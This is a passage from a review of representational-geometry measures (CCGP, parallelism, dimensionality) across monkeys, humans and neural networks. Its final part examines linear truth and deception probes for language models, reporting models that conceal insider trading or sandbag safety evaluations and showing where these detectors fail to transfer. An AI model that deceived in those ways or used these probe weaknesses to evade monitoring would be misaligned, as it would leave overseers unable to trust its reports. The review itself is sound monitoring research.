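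The researchers moved the electrodes forward before every session to pick up new neurons, so they did not follow individual neurons through learning. The recordings from later stages also probably came from deeper tissue. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the change, though, because neurons again responded strongly to irrelevant differences after the researchers introduced the new colors, and these responses faded again with training. The researchers also found a similar shift in older recordings from four other monkeys, made before and after the animals learned to judge whether two shapes matched.

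### Two monkeys with equal accuracy

Individuals can also reach the same level of performance with different neural geometries. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) compared two trained monkeys that chose a left or right target by looking at it. A vertical gray rectangle or a yellow square meant "choose the same side as last time", and a horizontal gray rectangle or a purple square meant "switch sides". A monkey could therefore group the four cues by appearance or by the rule they signalled.

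The researchers used 205 neurons from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of the first monkey and 188 from the second. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the cue appeared, the cue's shape had the highest CCGP in the first monkey, and the rule had the highest in the second. In the first monkey, a decoder could read the rule but did not generalize, and SD was higher than in the second. In the second monkey, a linear decoder couldn't read the shape. Yet the two monkeys were equally accurate, so high accuracy on familiar cues didn't require an abstract format for the rule at this stage of the trial. The rule did become abstract in the first monkey after the cue disappeared.

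These differences led the researchers to look again at the behavior. The first monkey's reaction times depended on the shape of the cue and the second monkey's on the rule, which matched the geometry in both cases. The match is suggestive but weak evidence, because with two monkeys and two possible groupings it would happen by chance one time in four. The first monkey's result is also less clear than the second's. The paper gives the p-value for its shape effect as 0.002 in the text and 0.02 in a caption, and the researchers treat its rule effect as absent although the p-value is 0.05.

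To see whether such a link also appears in artificial networks, Fascianelli and colleagues trained 80 recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into each other, on the same task. They stopped training each network once it answered at least 90% of trials correctly, which took tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of trials. Networks that learned quickly tended to have a higher CCGP for shape relative to rule, while slow learners tended to show the reverse. The CCGP for shape minus the CCGP for rule had a correlation of −0.48 with the amount of training and 0.39 with how much more reaction times depended on shape than on rule. The link thus holds in a much larger sample than two monkeys, but the geometry accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the networks' reaction-time patterns.

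The researchers' explanation is that a fast learner makes only small changes to its initial activity, which already keeps shape separate because the network receives shape and color as separate inputs. A slow learner reshapes its activity more thoroughly around the task. The second monkey did need longer training, because it tended to repeat its previous choice. But nobody recorded the monkeys' neurons during training, so it is unknown whether their geometries diverged in this way.

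### Whether learning expands or compresses the code

In the prefrontal learning study, SD fell as generalization improved. In the patients' hippocampus, both SD and generalization were higher when patients inferred, with SD at 0.62 compared with 0.57 when they did not. These results conflict less than they seem to, because SD is an average accuracy and can rise without any nonlinear mixing. Suppose noise-free activity encodes just one of three two-valued variables. Its SD over the 35 dichotomies is 0.63, since many dichotomies partly overlap with that variable. If learning adds a second variable at right angles to the first, SD rises to 0.70, even if decoding accuracy for the exclusive-or of the two stays at chance.

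Part of the rise in the hippocampus therefore probably came from context becoming readable. Nonlinear mixing seems to have increased too, since decoders could read parity only in inference-present sessions. Parity is the dichotomy in which changing any one variable moves a condition to the other side, and like the exclusive-or, it requires nonlinear mixing.

Two differences between the experiments could explain the rest. The patients needed both the image and the context for every answer, whereas the monkeys could ignore the shape's width and, once they knew the combination, the separate color and shape as well. The patients also had only about 20 minutes of practice per session, while the monkeys had weeks, and expansion may come before compression. In the monkeys' second experiment, neurons at first responded mainly to whether the colors were old or new. Their responses then became randomly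 mixed, and only later concentrated on context.

The prefrontal learning study proposes that training methods also matter. Researchers often teach monkeys a complex task in pieces, or switch between blocks in which different features are relevant, which may encourage the brain to keep currently irrelevant information. That effect would help explain why the object-memory experiment in the previous section found nearly maximal dimensionality in fully trained monkeys.

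Other recordings also suggest that the direction depends on what the animal has to learn. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, imaged thousands of hippocampal neurons as mice learned to collect rewards on two slightly different virtual tracks. According to Bingman's (2025) summary in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, the mice ended up with separate, orthogonal activity patterns that distinguished the tracks' different outcomes. The monkeys' color pairs, by contrast, came to share a code because they called for the same responses. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, found that monkeys' prefrontal activity had more dimensions across blocks in which they learned the values of new objects than across blocks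 in which they learned the values of actions. Activity patterns were less similar between object blocks than between action blocks.

In both the study of patients and the study of monkeys learning the exclusive-or, variables the task requires came to generalize better, regardless of how SD changed. Neither study shows that better generalization causes the behavior. Once a patient has worked out which context applies, hippocampal neurons may represent that conclusion in an abstract format even if some other process reached it. Experiments that disturb the brain can help test for causation. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, for example, high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity and lowered its CCGP. Another approach would be to measure the geometry first and use it to predict later behavior. Fascianelli and colleagues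 expect that their second monkey would have learned new cues for the same two rules faster than the first, but they did not test either monkey on new cues.

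## Artificial networks measured with the same metrics

In a brain, nobody knows in advance which variables should be in an abstract format, so it is hard to check whether CCGP identifies the right ones. Researchers can check this in an artificial network because they decide what it learns. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also tried their measures on a small network they had trained.

### A network with known training

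The network received images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8, giving eight conditions and 35 balanced dichotomies, as in the button task. Its task was to classify each digit as odd or even and as greater than 4 or not. It had two hidden layers of 100 units each. The images had no structure that singled out either variable, only accidental resemblances between digits, such as 1 and 7.

After training, linear probes on the second hidden layer could read all 35 dichotomies, with a shattering dimensionality (SD) of 0.96. Only parity and magnitude, the two variables the network had learned to report, had a CCGP above that of randomly placed conditions. They also had the highest parallelism scores. Held-out accuracy alone would not have identified them. CCGP gave no false positives among the other 33 dichotomies, although one would not have been surprising with a chance range of two standard deviations.

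This is an easy case, because the outputs read parity and magnitude directly from the layer the researchers probed. In the monkeys' task, context is neither visible in the image nor part of the response. Bernardi and colleagues simulated that task with a second network, which learned from rewards instead of correct answers. In a considerable fraction of training runs, the last layer represented context in an abstract format just before the image appeared. Other runs gave different results, so training on the same task with the same method doesn't guarantee the same geometry. The network also represented the previous reward more abstractly when the context switched more often, which makes sense because a missing reward is the only sign of a switch.

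The digit network's SD shows that its outputs could have read almost any other dichotomy from the same layer, so a network can report a variable without having it in an abstract format. This leaves open why training gave parity and magnitude that format.

### The effect of learning many tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023) offer an explanation in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They described each stimulus by five continuous variables, much as one might describe a berry by its color and shape. A first network scrambled these variables into sparse patterns with an effective dimensionality of about 190. Probes trained on the patterns from one half of the stimulus space did much worse in the other half. A second network received the scrambled patterns and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once, each dividing the five-dimensional space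 with a random flat boundary.

The researchers then trained a probe for a new task on stimuli from one half of the space and tested it on the other half, which is a continuous version of CCGP. When the second network had learned only one task, its activity collapsed onto a line that separated the two answers, and probes for other tasks did poorly. With eight tasks, probe accuracy in the untrained half exceeded 90%. A stricter test used linear regression to predict a variable's exact value in the untrained half. With nine tasks, the regression explained more than 80% of the variance, although the network had received only yes-or-no labels.

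The output layer computes weighted sums of the hidden activity, so training pushes that activity to encode the answers to all the tasks linearly. When the boundaries are flat, the answers are correlated and vary mainly along as many dimensions as there are tasks or variables, whichever is fewer. With more tasks than variables, training strengthens a component of about five dimensions that closely follows the variables.

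If this account is right, tasks without a shared structure should not have the same effect. To test this, Johnston and Fusi divided the stimulus space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to one of two categories. The answers to two such tasks are almost unrelated, so each new task needs roughly one new dimension. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop an abstract format for the original variables. But when networks learned 15 flat-boundary tasks together with 45 grid tasks, the variables still generalized well. Johnston and Fusi think these networks solve the flat-boundary tasks with one shared structure and add a smaller nonlinear part for each grid task, which would give an arrangement like the distorted square.

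The effect also appeared with images of chairs and simple shapes, and when networks learned from rewards, although they then failed to learn some of the tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for recurrent networks, where each task keeps the representation from fitting the others too narrowly. Johnston and Fusi predict from their results that an animal trained on many tasks will have an abstract format only for the variables those tasks use. Other variables should remain decodable, but their decoders should generalize poorly.

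### Inputs, outputs and activation functions

For a simple enough network, we can calculate how parallel a variable's directions become. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve the case of a two-layer network without nonlinearities that learns about two binary variables, such as shape and color. In the worked example from the theory section, the cosine between a variable's two directions depended only on ν = g²/a², which compares the strength of the interaction with that of the variable itself. At the end of training, the cosine depends on this ratio in both the inputs and the target outputs:

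$$\cos\theta=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_{\text{in}}\,\nu_{\text{out}}}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_{\text{in}}\,\nu_{\text{out}}}}$$

Suppose the four conditions start in a random arrangement, so that ν<sub>in</sub> = 1. If the network has to report only shape and color, ν<sub>out</sub> = 0 and the directions become parallel. If it also has to report their exclusive-or with equal weight, ν<sub>out</sub> = 1 and the directions end up at right angles. If the exclusive-or has half that weight, ν<sub>out</sub> = 0.25 and the cosine between the directions is one third. So the format of a variable depends partly on what else the network has to report.

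The derivation assumes that the data are symmetric in the two variables and that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden activity. Realistic networks can behave differently. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, the cosine did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

They also derive a formula for a probe's error in a new condition, and it matches the formula in the worked example. The formula requires re-centering the probe's scores there, so it leaves out threshold errors like the one in the parallelogram.

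The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output, affects the geometry a network learns. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer of either ReLU or tanh units to sort four randomly placed clusters of inputs into two classes. A ReLU unit outputs zero below a threshold and responds in proportion to its input above it, while a tanh unit levels off in both directions. Tanh networks took on the geometry of the outputs, with a high CCGP and PS for the class, while ReLU networks kept more of the geometry of the inputs. Ordinary probes could read the class in both. For groupings that the network had not learned, probe accuracy rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in tanh networks.

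The reason is that an input changes a unit's weights in proportion to the slope of the activation function at that input. The slope of a ReLU unit is zero for inputs that leave it inactive, so a unit that happens to respond to only one of two clusters in a class keeps learning from that cluster but not from the other. In a tanh unit, the slope shrinks where the response is already strong, which lets the response to the weaker cluster catch up. As a check, Alleman and colleagues capped the output of ReLU units, and the networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

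The difference between the two functions persisted in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers. But neither kind of one-layer network developed an abstract format when the two classes formed an exclusive-or of the inputs, and enough noise during training made tanh networks more like ReLU networks. In some tasks with few outputs, large differences in PS came with only small differences in CCGP.

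The digit network used tanh-like units, so its trained variables may have stood out more clearly than with ReLU. This matters for language models because their activation functions usually resemble ReLU more than tanh. Yang and colleagues find in theory that the geometry of ReLU networks depends less on the outputs and more on the inputs. They also prove that directions are less parallel after either kind of activation function than before it. When they removed nonlinearities in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, directions became more parallel and linear probes generalized better.

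### New combinations of familiar rules

An abstract format should help a network handle new combinations of things it has already learned. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a task built from 12 rules, four of each of three types. The sensory rule determined which feature of two stimuli to attend to, such as the color red. The logic rule determined what to check, such as whether both stimuli had the feature, and the motor rule determined which finger to use. Taking one rule of each type gives 64 combinations.

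People practiced four combinations and then did the task in a brain scanner. They were right 88% of the time on practiced combinations and 84% on new ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Sensory rules had their highest parallelism scores in higher visual areas and areas that direct visual attention, logic rules in frontal and parietal areas, and motor rules in areas that control movement. The average scores in the regions with significant effects were modest, at 0.15, 0.22 and 0.29.

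The researchers then trained networks with two hidden layers. Before the networks saw the full task, some learned single rules, some learned pairs of rules and some learned both:

| Training before the full task | Accuracy on all 64 combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Single rules | 32% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92% |

PS was higher after training on single rules than with no training, and higher still after training on pairs of rules. Training on both did not increase PS significantly further, but accuracy rose from 71% to 92%. Something besides parallel directions must account for that improvement.

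Ito and colleagues also tracked networks during the combined training and found a correlation of 0.88 between PS and accuracy on the full task. They conclude that the abstract format directly helped the networks generalize. But both measures rose during training, and any two measures that do so will be correlated. Each rule also had its own input unit, which is already a perfectly abstract format, so the networks only had to preserve this format, not discover it.

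### A hidden context in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied CCGP and PS to language models doing a text version of the task that Courellis and colleagues gave to patients. Four pseudowords, such as "baf" and "teq", replaced the images. The correct answer to each was "left" or "right" and earned $25 or $5. As before, all four answers reversed every 15 to 32 trials. Each session had up to 320 trials and its own set of pseudowords.

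The researchers ran 30 sessions with each of 11 open-weight models, four from the Llama family and seven from the Qwen family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also collected 40 sessions from proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could study only these models' behavior. The human sample was 58 people recruited online, who did one session each.

For the open-weight models, the prompt listed all earlier trials, one per line, followed by the new pseudoword. The model's answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it gave the higher score. The list always showed the correct response and its reward, whatever the model had predicted. After a switch, a person who made a mistake saw "$0", while the model saw "baf" rewarded for the opposite response from a few lines earlier. The models therefore received a correct example of the new rules, although Zeng and Wang describe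 them as recovering from a single piece of negative feedback. A model could also use this example to find an earlier stretch of the list where "baf" had the same response, and copy the other answers from there.

The researchers screened and sorted the sessions much as Courellis and colleagues had, by accuracy on the first new pseudoword after the trial that revealed the switch. Inference was present in 16.2% of sessions with the open-weight models. This share rose with model size (correlation of 0.83 across the 11 models).

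In inference-present sessions, accuracy on this trial jumped to about 80% for models and over 90% for people. Zeng and Wang see the similar curves as evidence that people and models adapt by a similar mechanism. But they had selected these sessions for high accuracy on that trial, so the jump was bound to appear in both groups.

People showed inference in a larger share of sessions than models did, but the samples are not comparable. The researchers kept only the 41 people whose overall accuracy was at least 80%, and set no such minimum for models. Someone who relearned each pseudoword separately would make about four mistakes per block, even if each took only one mistake to relearn. Blocks averaged 23 or 24 trials, so this person's accuracy would be about 83% at best. The 80% minimum therefore probably removed many people who did not infer.

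### Geometry in sessions with and without inference

To measure geometry, Zeng and Wang saved the models' activity at two points in each trial: just before the pseudoword and just after it, when the model was about to answer. They joined the activity of all layers except the first and last into one vector, kept only trials that the model got right, and sorted these into eight conditions by context, response and reward. CCGP and PS followed the procedure of Bernardi and colleagues. The results for context were:

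| Stage | Measure | Inference absent | Inference present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pseudoword | Ordinary accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.026 |
| Before the pseudoword | CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.027 |
| Before the pseudoword | PS | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.104 |
| After the pseudoword | Ordinary accuracy | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.133 |
| After the pseudoword | CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 | 0.090 |
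| After the pseudoword | PS | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.081 |

All six differences were statistically significant. After the pseudoword, the differences were clearest in the top third of the layers, where ordinary accuracy rose by 0.180, CCGP by 0.155 and PS by 0.064. Context was the only one of the four named variables for which all three measures increased. For reward, CCGP and PS fell.

Zeng and Wang conclude that inference is associated with a more abstract format for context, not just with context being easier to decode. Their results support this only weakly, because ordinary decoding accuracy after the pseudoword rose by more than CCGP did, and easier decoding alone could raise CCGP.

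In a second analysis, which allows a closer comparison, the researchers trained context probes on some pseudowords and tested them on others. In sessions without inference, ordinary accuracy was 0.788 and accuracy on the new pseudowords was 0.754; with inference, they were 0.862 and 0.850. The loss from moving to new pseudowords shrank from 0.034 to 0.012, which is some evidence of a better format. But the loss was small even without inference, so the main difference between the two groups of sessions is how accurately the probes could read context overall.

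CCGP was only 0.576 in the first analysis, while probes in the second generalized with an accuracy of 0.754, probably because the first analysis often leaves out different pseudowords from the two contexts. If activity encoded the pseudoword perfectly and the context not at all, a probe tested on "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2 would get both wrong, because its training data included "baf" only in context 2 and "teq" only in context 1. This would happen in 12 of the 16 splits. In the other four, the same pseudoword is left out of both contexts and the probe would perform at chance. Its average accuracy would be about 0.13, far below the usual chance level of 0.5. Consistent with this, CCGP in the lowest layers of the unmodified models was only 0.29. A rise in CCGP can therefore mean that context has become stronger relative to the pseudoword, without any change in how parallel the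 context directions are.

The comparison between sessions also mixes different models. Larger models had more inference-present sessions and higher ordinary accuracy for context. The significance test shuffled the labels "present" and "absent" across all sessions, not within each model. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from model size and have little to do with inference. Comparing sessions within each model would avoid this problem.

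Zeng and Wang made one comparison within inference-present sessions and found that context geometry was weaker on error trials than on correct ones. As with the patients, this could be simply because the activity still encoded the old context on some error trials.

### High CCGP without inference

In sessions without inference, context CCGP was already 0.884 before the pseudoword appeared, so a high CCGP for context is not enough to produce inference.

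Timing may explain part of this. The geometric measures average over correct trials from the whole session, most of which come well after a switch, when the list contains many examples of the current rules. The behavioral test uses only one trial per block, when the list contains just one such example. A model could therefore represent context clearly by the tenth trial of a block but not yet by the second.

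The baseline score is also easier to achieve than it seems. In the monkeys, Bernardi and colleagues sorted the activity before the image by the conditions of the previous trial, which the animal had already experienced. Zeng and Wang sorted their model's activity by the response and reward of the coming trial, which depend on a pseudoword the model has not yet received. Probes at this stage could identify the pseudoword only at about chance level. The four conditions within a context should therefore produce nearly the same activity, so a probe loses almost nothing if one of them is missing from its training. CCGP should then be about equal to ordinary accuracy, and the results match this: CCGP was 0.884 and ordinary accuracy was 0.895. The score shows that context could be decoded but gives little evidence about whether its format was abstract.

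The same reasoning applies to PS, which showed the largest change before the pseudoword. If the conditions within a context are alike, the directions between contexts differ only by noise in the averages. PS then measures the strength of the context signal relative to this noise. Its rise from 0.598 to 0.702 could simply mean that the signal was stronger in sessions with inference.

### Training the task or training the geometry

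Correlations like these don't show whether the geometry contributes to inference, so Zeng and Wang also modified the models with two methods. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones unchanged.

In the first intervention, models learned to predict the responses and rewards in new sequences from the same task, with different pseudowords. The researchers left out the trial that revealed each switch, because its answer is unpredictable. The second intervention used no prediction at all. A loss function called GeoStruct sorted the activity at each pseudoword by the true context, response and reward, and averaged it within each of the eight conditions. It then penalized the model when the directions that separate the two contexts were not parallel across the other variables, and did the same for response and reward. The behavioral results were:

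| Models | Inference-present sessions | Accuracy on the first new pseudoword |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| Trained on task sequences | 76.1% | 0.77 |
| Trained with GeoStruct | 43.2% | 0.63 |

The accuracies are the better guide to the size of the effects, because a moderate gain in accuracy can move many sessions across the significance threshold for inference.

Training on task sequences also changed the geometry, as it did in the small networks. Averaged over layers, context PS rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666. Ordinary accuracy rose more than CCGP, from 0.750 to 0.869. This doesn't show that the new geometry caused the improvement, since training could have caused both independently.

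The test sequences came from the same generator as the training sequences, with two contexts, complete reversals and the same range of block lengths. A model could exploit these regularities instead of becoming better at inferring hidden contexts in general. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* (Hummos, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in recurrent networks that predict numbers whose average switches between two values. Networks that saw long stretches of data during training adapted almost optimally to switches at the usual intervals. In shorter blocks they reacted too weakly to the switch, and in longer blocks they reacted to switches that had not occurred. Testing the fine-tuned language models with other block lengths, or with switches that reverse only some of the answers, would show how far their improvement extends.

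GeoStruct is the stronger evidence that geometry matters, because its loss does not reward the model for producing the word "left" or "right". Its effect also depended on which layers the researchers applied it to. Applying it to the lowest third of the layers raised accuracy on the first new pseudoword by only 0.048, which was not significant after correction. The increase was 0.166 for the middle third and 0.206 for the highest third. These are the layers where context became more parallel and generalized better.

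Still, the loss may have changed more than the angles between directions. It uses the true context of every trial, which the model can only infer from the list of earlier trials. If the activity contains no information about context, the differences between the two contexts are mostly noise and point in unrelated directions. The easiest way to make them parallel may be to encode the context more strongly, so GeoStruct could teach a model to keep track of the context, much as ordinary training with context labels would. The method uses labels for the context that the model is supposed to infer, although Zeng and Wang describe it as working without additional annotations.

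The loss also uses the correct responses. A pseudoword that calls for "left" in one context calls for "right" in the other, so a model that encodes only the pseudoword can't have parallel directions for the response. To satisfy the loss, it has to combine the pseudoword with the context, which is the computation the task requires. In effect, the loss supervises most of the task, though GeoStruct doesn't specify which group of conditions goes with which word. The model can get that from the list of earlier trials.

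The two interventions also give reason to doubt that parallel directions were the main cause, because the one with the higher PS improved accuracy less. PS reached about 0.87 in the highest layers when GeoStruct was applied there, compared with an average of 0.638 after training on task sequences. Accuracy on the first new pseudoword rose by 0.21 with GeoStruct and by 0.32 with sequence training. The comparison is rough because the PS values cover different sets of layers, but it suggests that sequence training taught the models something useful that PS does not measure.

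To separate these explanations, researchers could train a control model with a loss that makes context and response easy to read but does not reward parallel directions. If inference improved as much as with GeoStruct, the benefit would come from the labels. If it improved less, even though probes could read both variables equally well, the parallel directions would account for part of GeoStruct's benefit.

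## Transfer tests of truth and deception probes in language models

Zeng and Wang could apply CCGP to language models because their task had eight well-defined conditions. Researchers who want to detect lies rarely have such a task. They usually train a probe on one dataset, such as true and false statements about cities, and test it on another, such as replies in which a model hides insider trading. This is an informal cross-condition test, but its results are harder to interpret than CCGP.

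In the button task, a left-out condition is a new combination of familiar values. But two deception datasets usually differ in topic, length, instructions and much else, so if a probe fails on the second dataset, we can't tell which difference caused the failure. A probe that succeeds may be relying on a confound that the two datasets share. Many studies also report only one training set and a few test sets, not every possible split.

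Most of these studies compare the AUROC with 0.5 and don't check how well an arbitrary direction would do. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Geometry of Lies* by scoring 1,000 random directions in the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as lie detectors. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. In one of its datasets, where models claim not to know the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer, the central 95% of the random directions had AUROCs as high as 0.926.

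This happens because the lies and the honest answers are worded differently. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. This difference shifts the activity along many directions, and a random direction usually picks up some of the shift. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so scores near 0.1 are about as common as scores near 0.9. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.109 on this set at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. The second score is barely outside the range of scores from random directions. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the same probe caught none of the 139 lies.

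### Truth probes and the word "not"

The first careful transfer tests used simple statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built small datasets from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and probed three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

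True statements are usually also probable, so a probe could succeed by detecting probable text. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability the 70B model assigned to the text. For negated city statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes did well on Spanish words, where truth and probability are positively correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative, so the truth probes must have used more than probability.

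According to Marks and Tegmark, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that earlier truth probes, built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark found an explanation in the 13B model. In its early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

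Their explanation is that the activity encodes truth and at least one other feature. This other feature could be something like close association, which links "Paris" with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements uses both features. If this is right, adding negated statements to the training set should make the probe rely less on association. Probes trained on both kinds of statement did generalize better on average, mainly because they improved on other negated statements.

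### A truth direction and a direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), turned this into a model with two truth directions. One, t<sub>G</sub>, separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated. The other, t<sub>P</sub>, flips with the statement's polarity, that is, whether it is affirmative or negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise, we can write the activity as

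$$x=\mu+p\,q+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where μ is the overall average and q separates affirmative from negated statements. The four conditions are then:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | μ + q + t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub> | μ − q + t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub> |
| False | μ + q − t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub> | μ − q − t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub> |

This is the distorted square from the theory section, with truth in place of context and polarity in place of reward. The term τp t<sub>P</sub> is the interaction. Subtracting the bottom row from the top gives 2(t<sub>G</sub> + t<sub>P</sub>) for affirmative statements and 2(t<sub>G</sub> − t<sub>P</sub>) for negated ones, so the cosine between the two directions is

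$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G+t_P\rVert\,\lVert t_G-t_P\rVert}$$

Whether the probe transfers depends on which of the two vectors is longer, as with a and g in the worked example. A probe trained on affirmative statements generalizes to negated ones if t<sub>G</sub> is longer and tends to reverse if t<sub>P</sub> is longer. Its threshold may also be wrong if q has a component along the probe's direction. In these terms, Marks and Tegmark saw that in the 13B model t<sub>P</sub> was longer in early layers, the two were about equal near layer 12, and t<sub>G</sub> was longer after that.

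Training on both affirmative and negated statements fixes this. If the two are equally common, τ and τp are uncorrelated, and a regression that predicts truth gains nothing from t<sub>P</sub>. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting classifier, TTPD. TTPD subtracts the average activity, then finds a truth direction by least-squares regression and a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It projects each statement onto both directions and classifies it from the two resulting numbers.

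According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD was 94% accurate on simple statements. It also detected LLaMA3-8B's own lies in 52 more realistic scenarios with 95% (± 2) accuracy, compared with 79% (± 8) for ordinary logistic regression.

In the discussion of that summary, a reader asked whether t<sub>G</sub> might be an interaction, for example between truth and whether the text is in French. If all the training statements are in English, this interaction is perfectly aliased with truth, so the two cannot be told apart. The reply was that the researchers could not rule this out, but the direction had worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and the realistic scenarios.

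Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later found limits to this generality. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, they report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions and how well probes generalized.

### From false statements to deceptive models

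A deceptive reply need not contain a false statement, so researchers have also tried to detect the intention to deceive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of instructions. In one instruction, the user asks the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and in the other, the user asks it to pretend to be a dishonest person. The reply is the same in both, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They also trained a probe on short role-play scenarios.

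Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat replies, the probes detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The probes transferred impressively well from artificial training data to these situations, but later studies found that they do not transfer to many other settings.

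Bajwa and Poesio (2026) repeated the approach on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They placed 306 true facts after a system prompt that described the assistant as honest or deceptive, and cut the last five words from each so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not. Three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. On two new datasets, pooled, the best probe reached only 0.722.

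The best AUROC was 0.992 on a dataset called AI Liar, but only 0.706 on Roleplaying. The pooled score mostly reflects Roleplaying, which supplies 742 of the 796 examples. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same reply, and only the background information in the system prompt makes one deceptive. The training pairs have the same structure. In Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the reply changes. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that probes trained on differences in context work best when the new deception also depends on context.

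They also suggest model size as a cause, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70B model. These explanations are compatible, because a larger model might represent deception in context and deception in content along more similar directions. But the two studies also differ in prompts and other details, so this comparison can't establish the effect of size.

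Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the choice of instructions was the problem. They generated 57 pairs, including 16 that each described a particular type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
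| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The researchers conclude that developers should match probes to the types of deception that concern them most, instead of looking for a universal detector. But the gain of 0.108 comes from choosing a probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore real, but choosing a probe either way requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

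A fairer test used artificial scenarios whose type of deception was known in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types and was among the three best for 8 of them. So matching helps, but less reliably than the table suggests. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so even the matched probes performed far below what was possible with the same activity.

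In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of training facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that these probes detect intent rather than content. The training procedure makes this almost inevitable, since each fact appears with both labels and only the instruction differs. The percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the researchers compared only three layers.

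### Probes that track obedience

In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. It gives a truthful but damaging answer, which the standard probe flags as deceptive. The probe may have reacted to the model's failure to play its part.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility systematically. They had three models answer factual questions both as the default assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant says. Under a different definition, a persona that sincerely states its own false belief isn't lying, and a probe that agrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. For a monitor that should protect users from falsehoods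 the model could have avoided, the researchers' definition makes sense.

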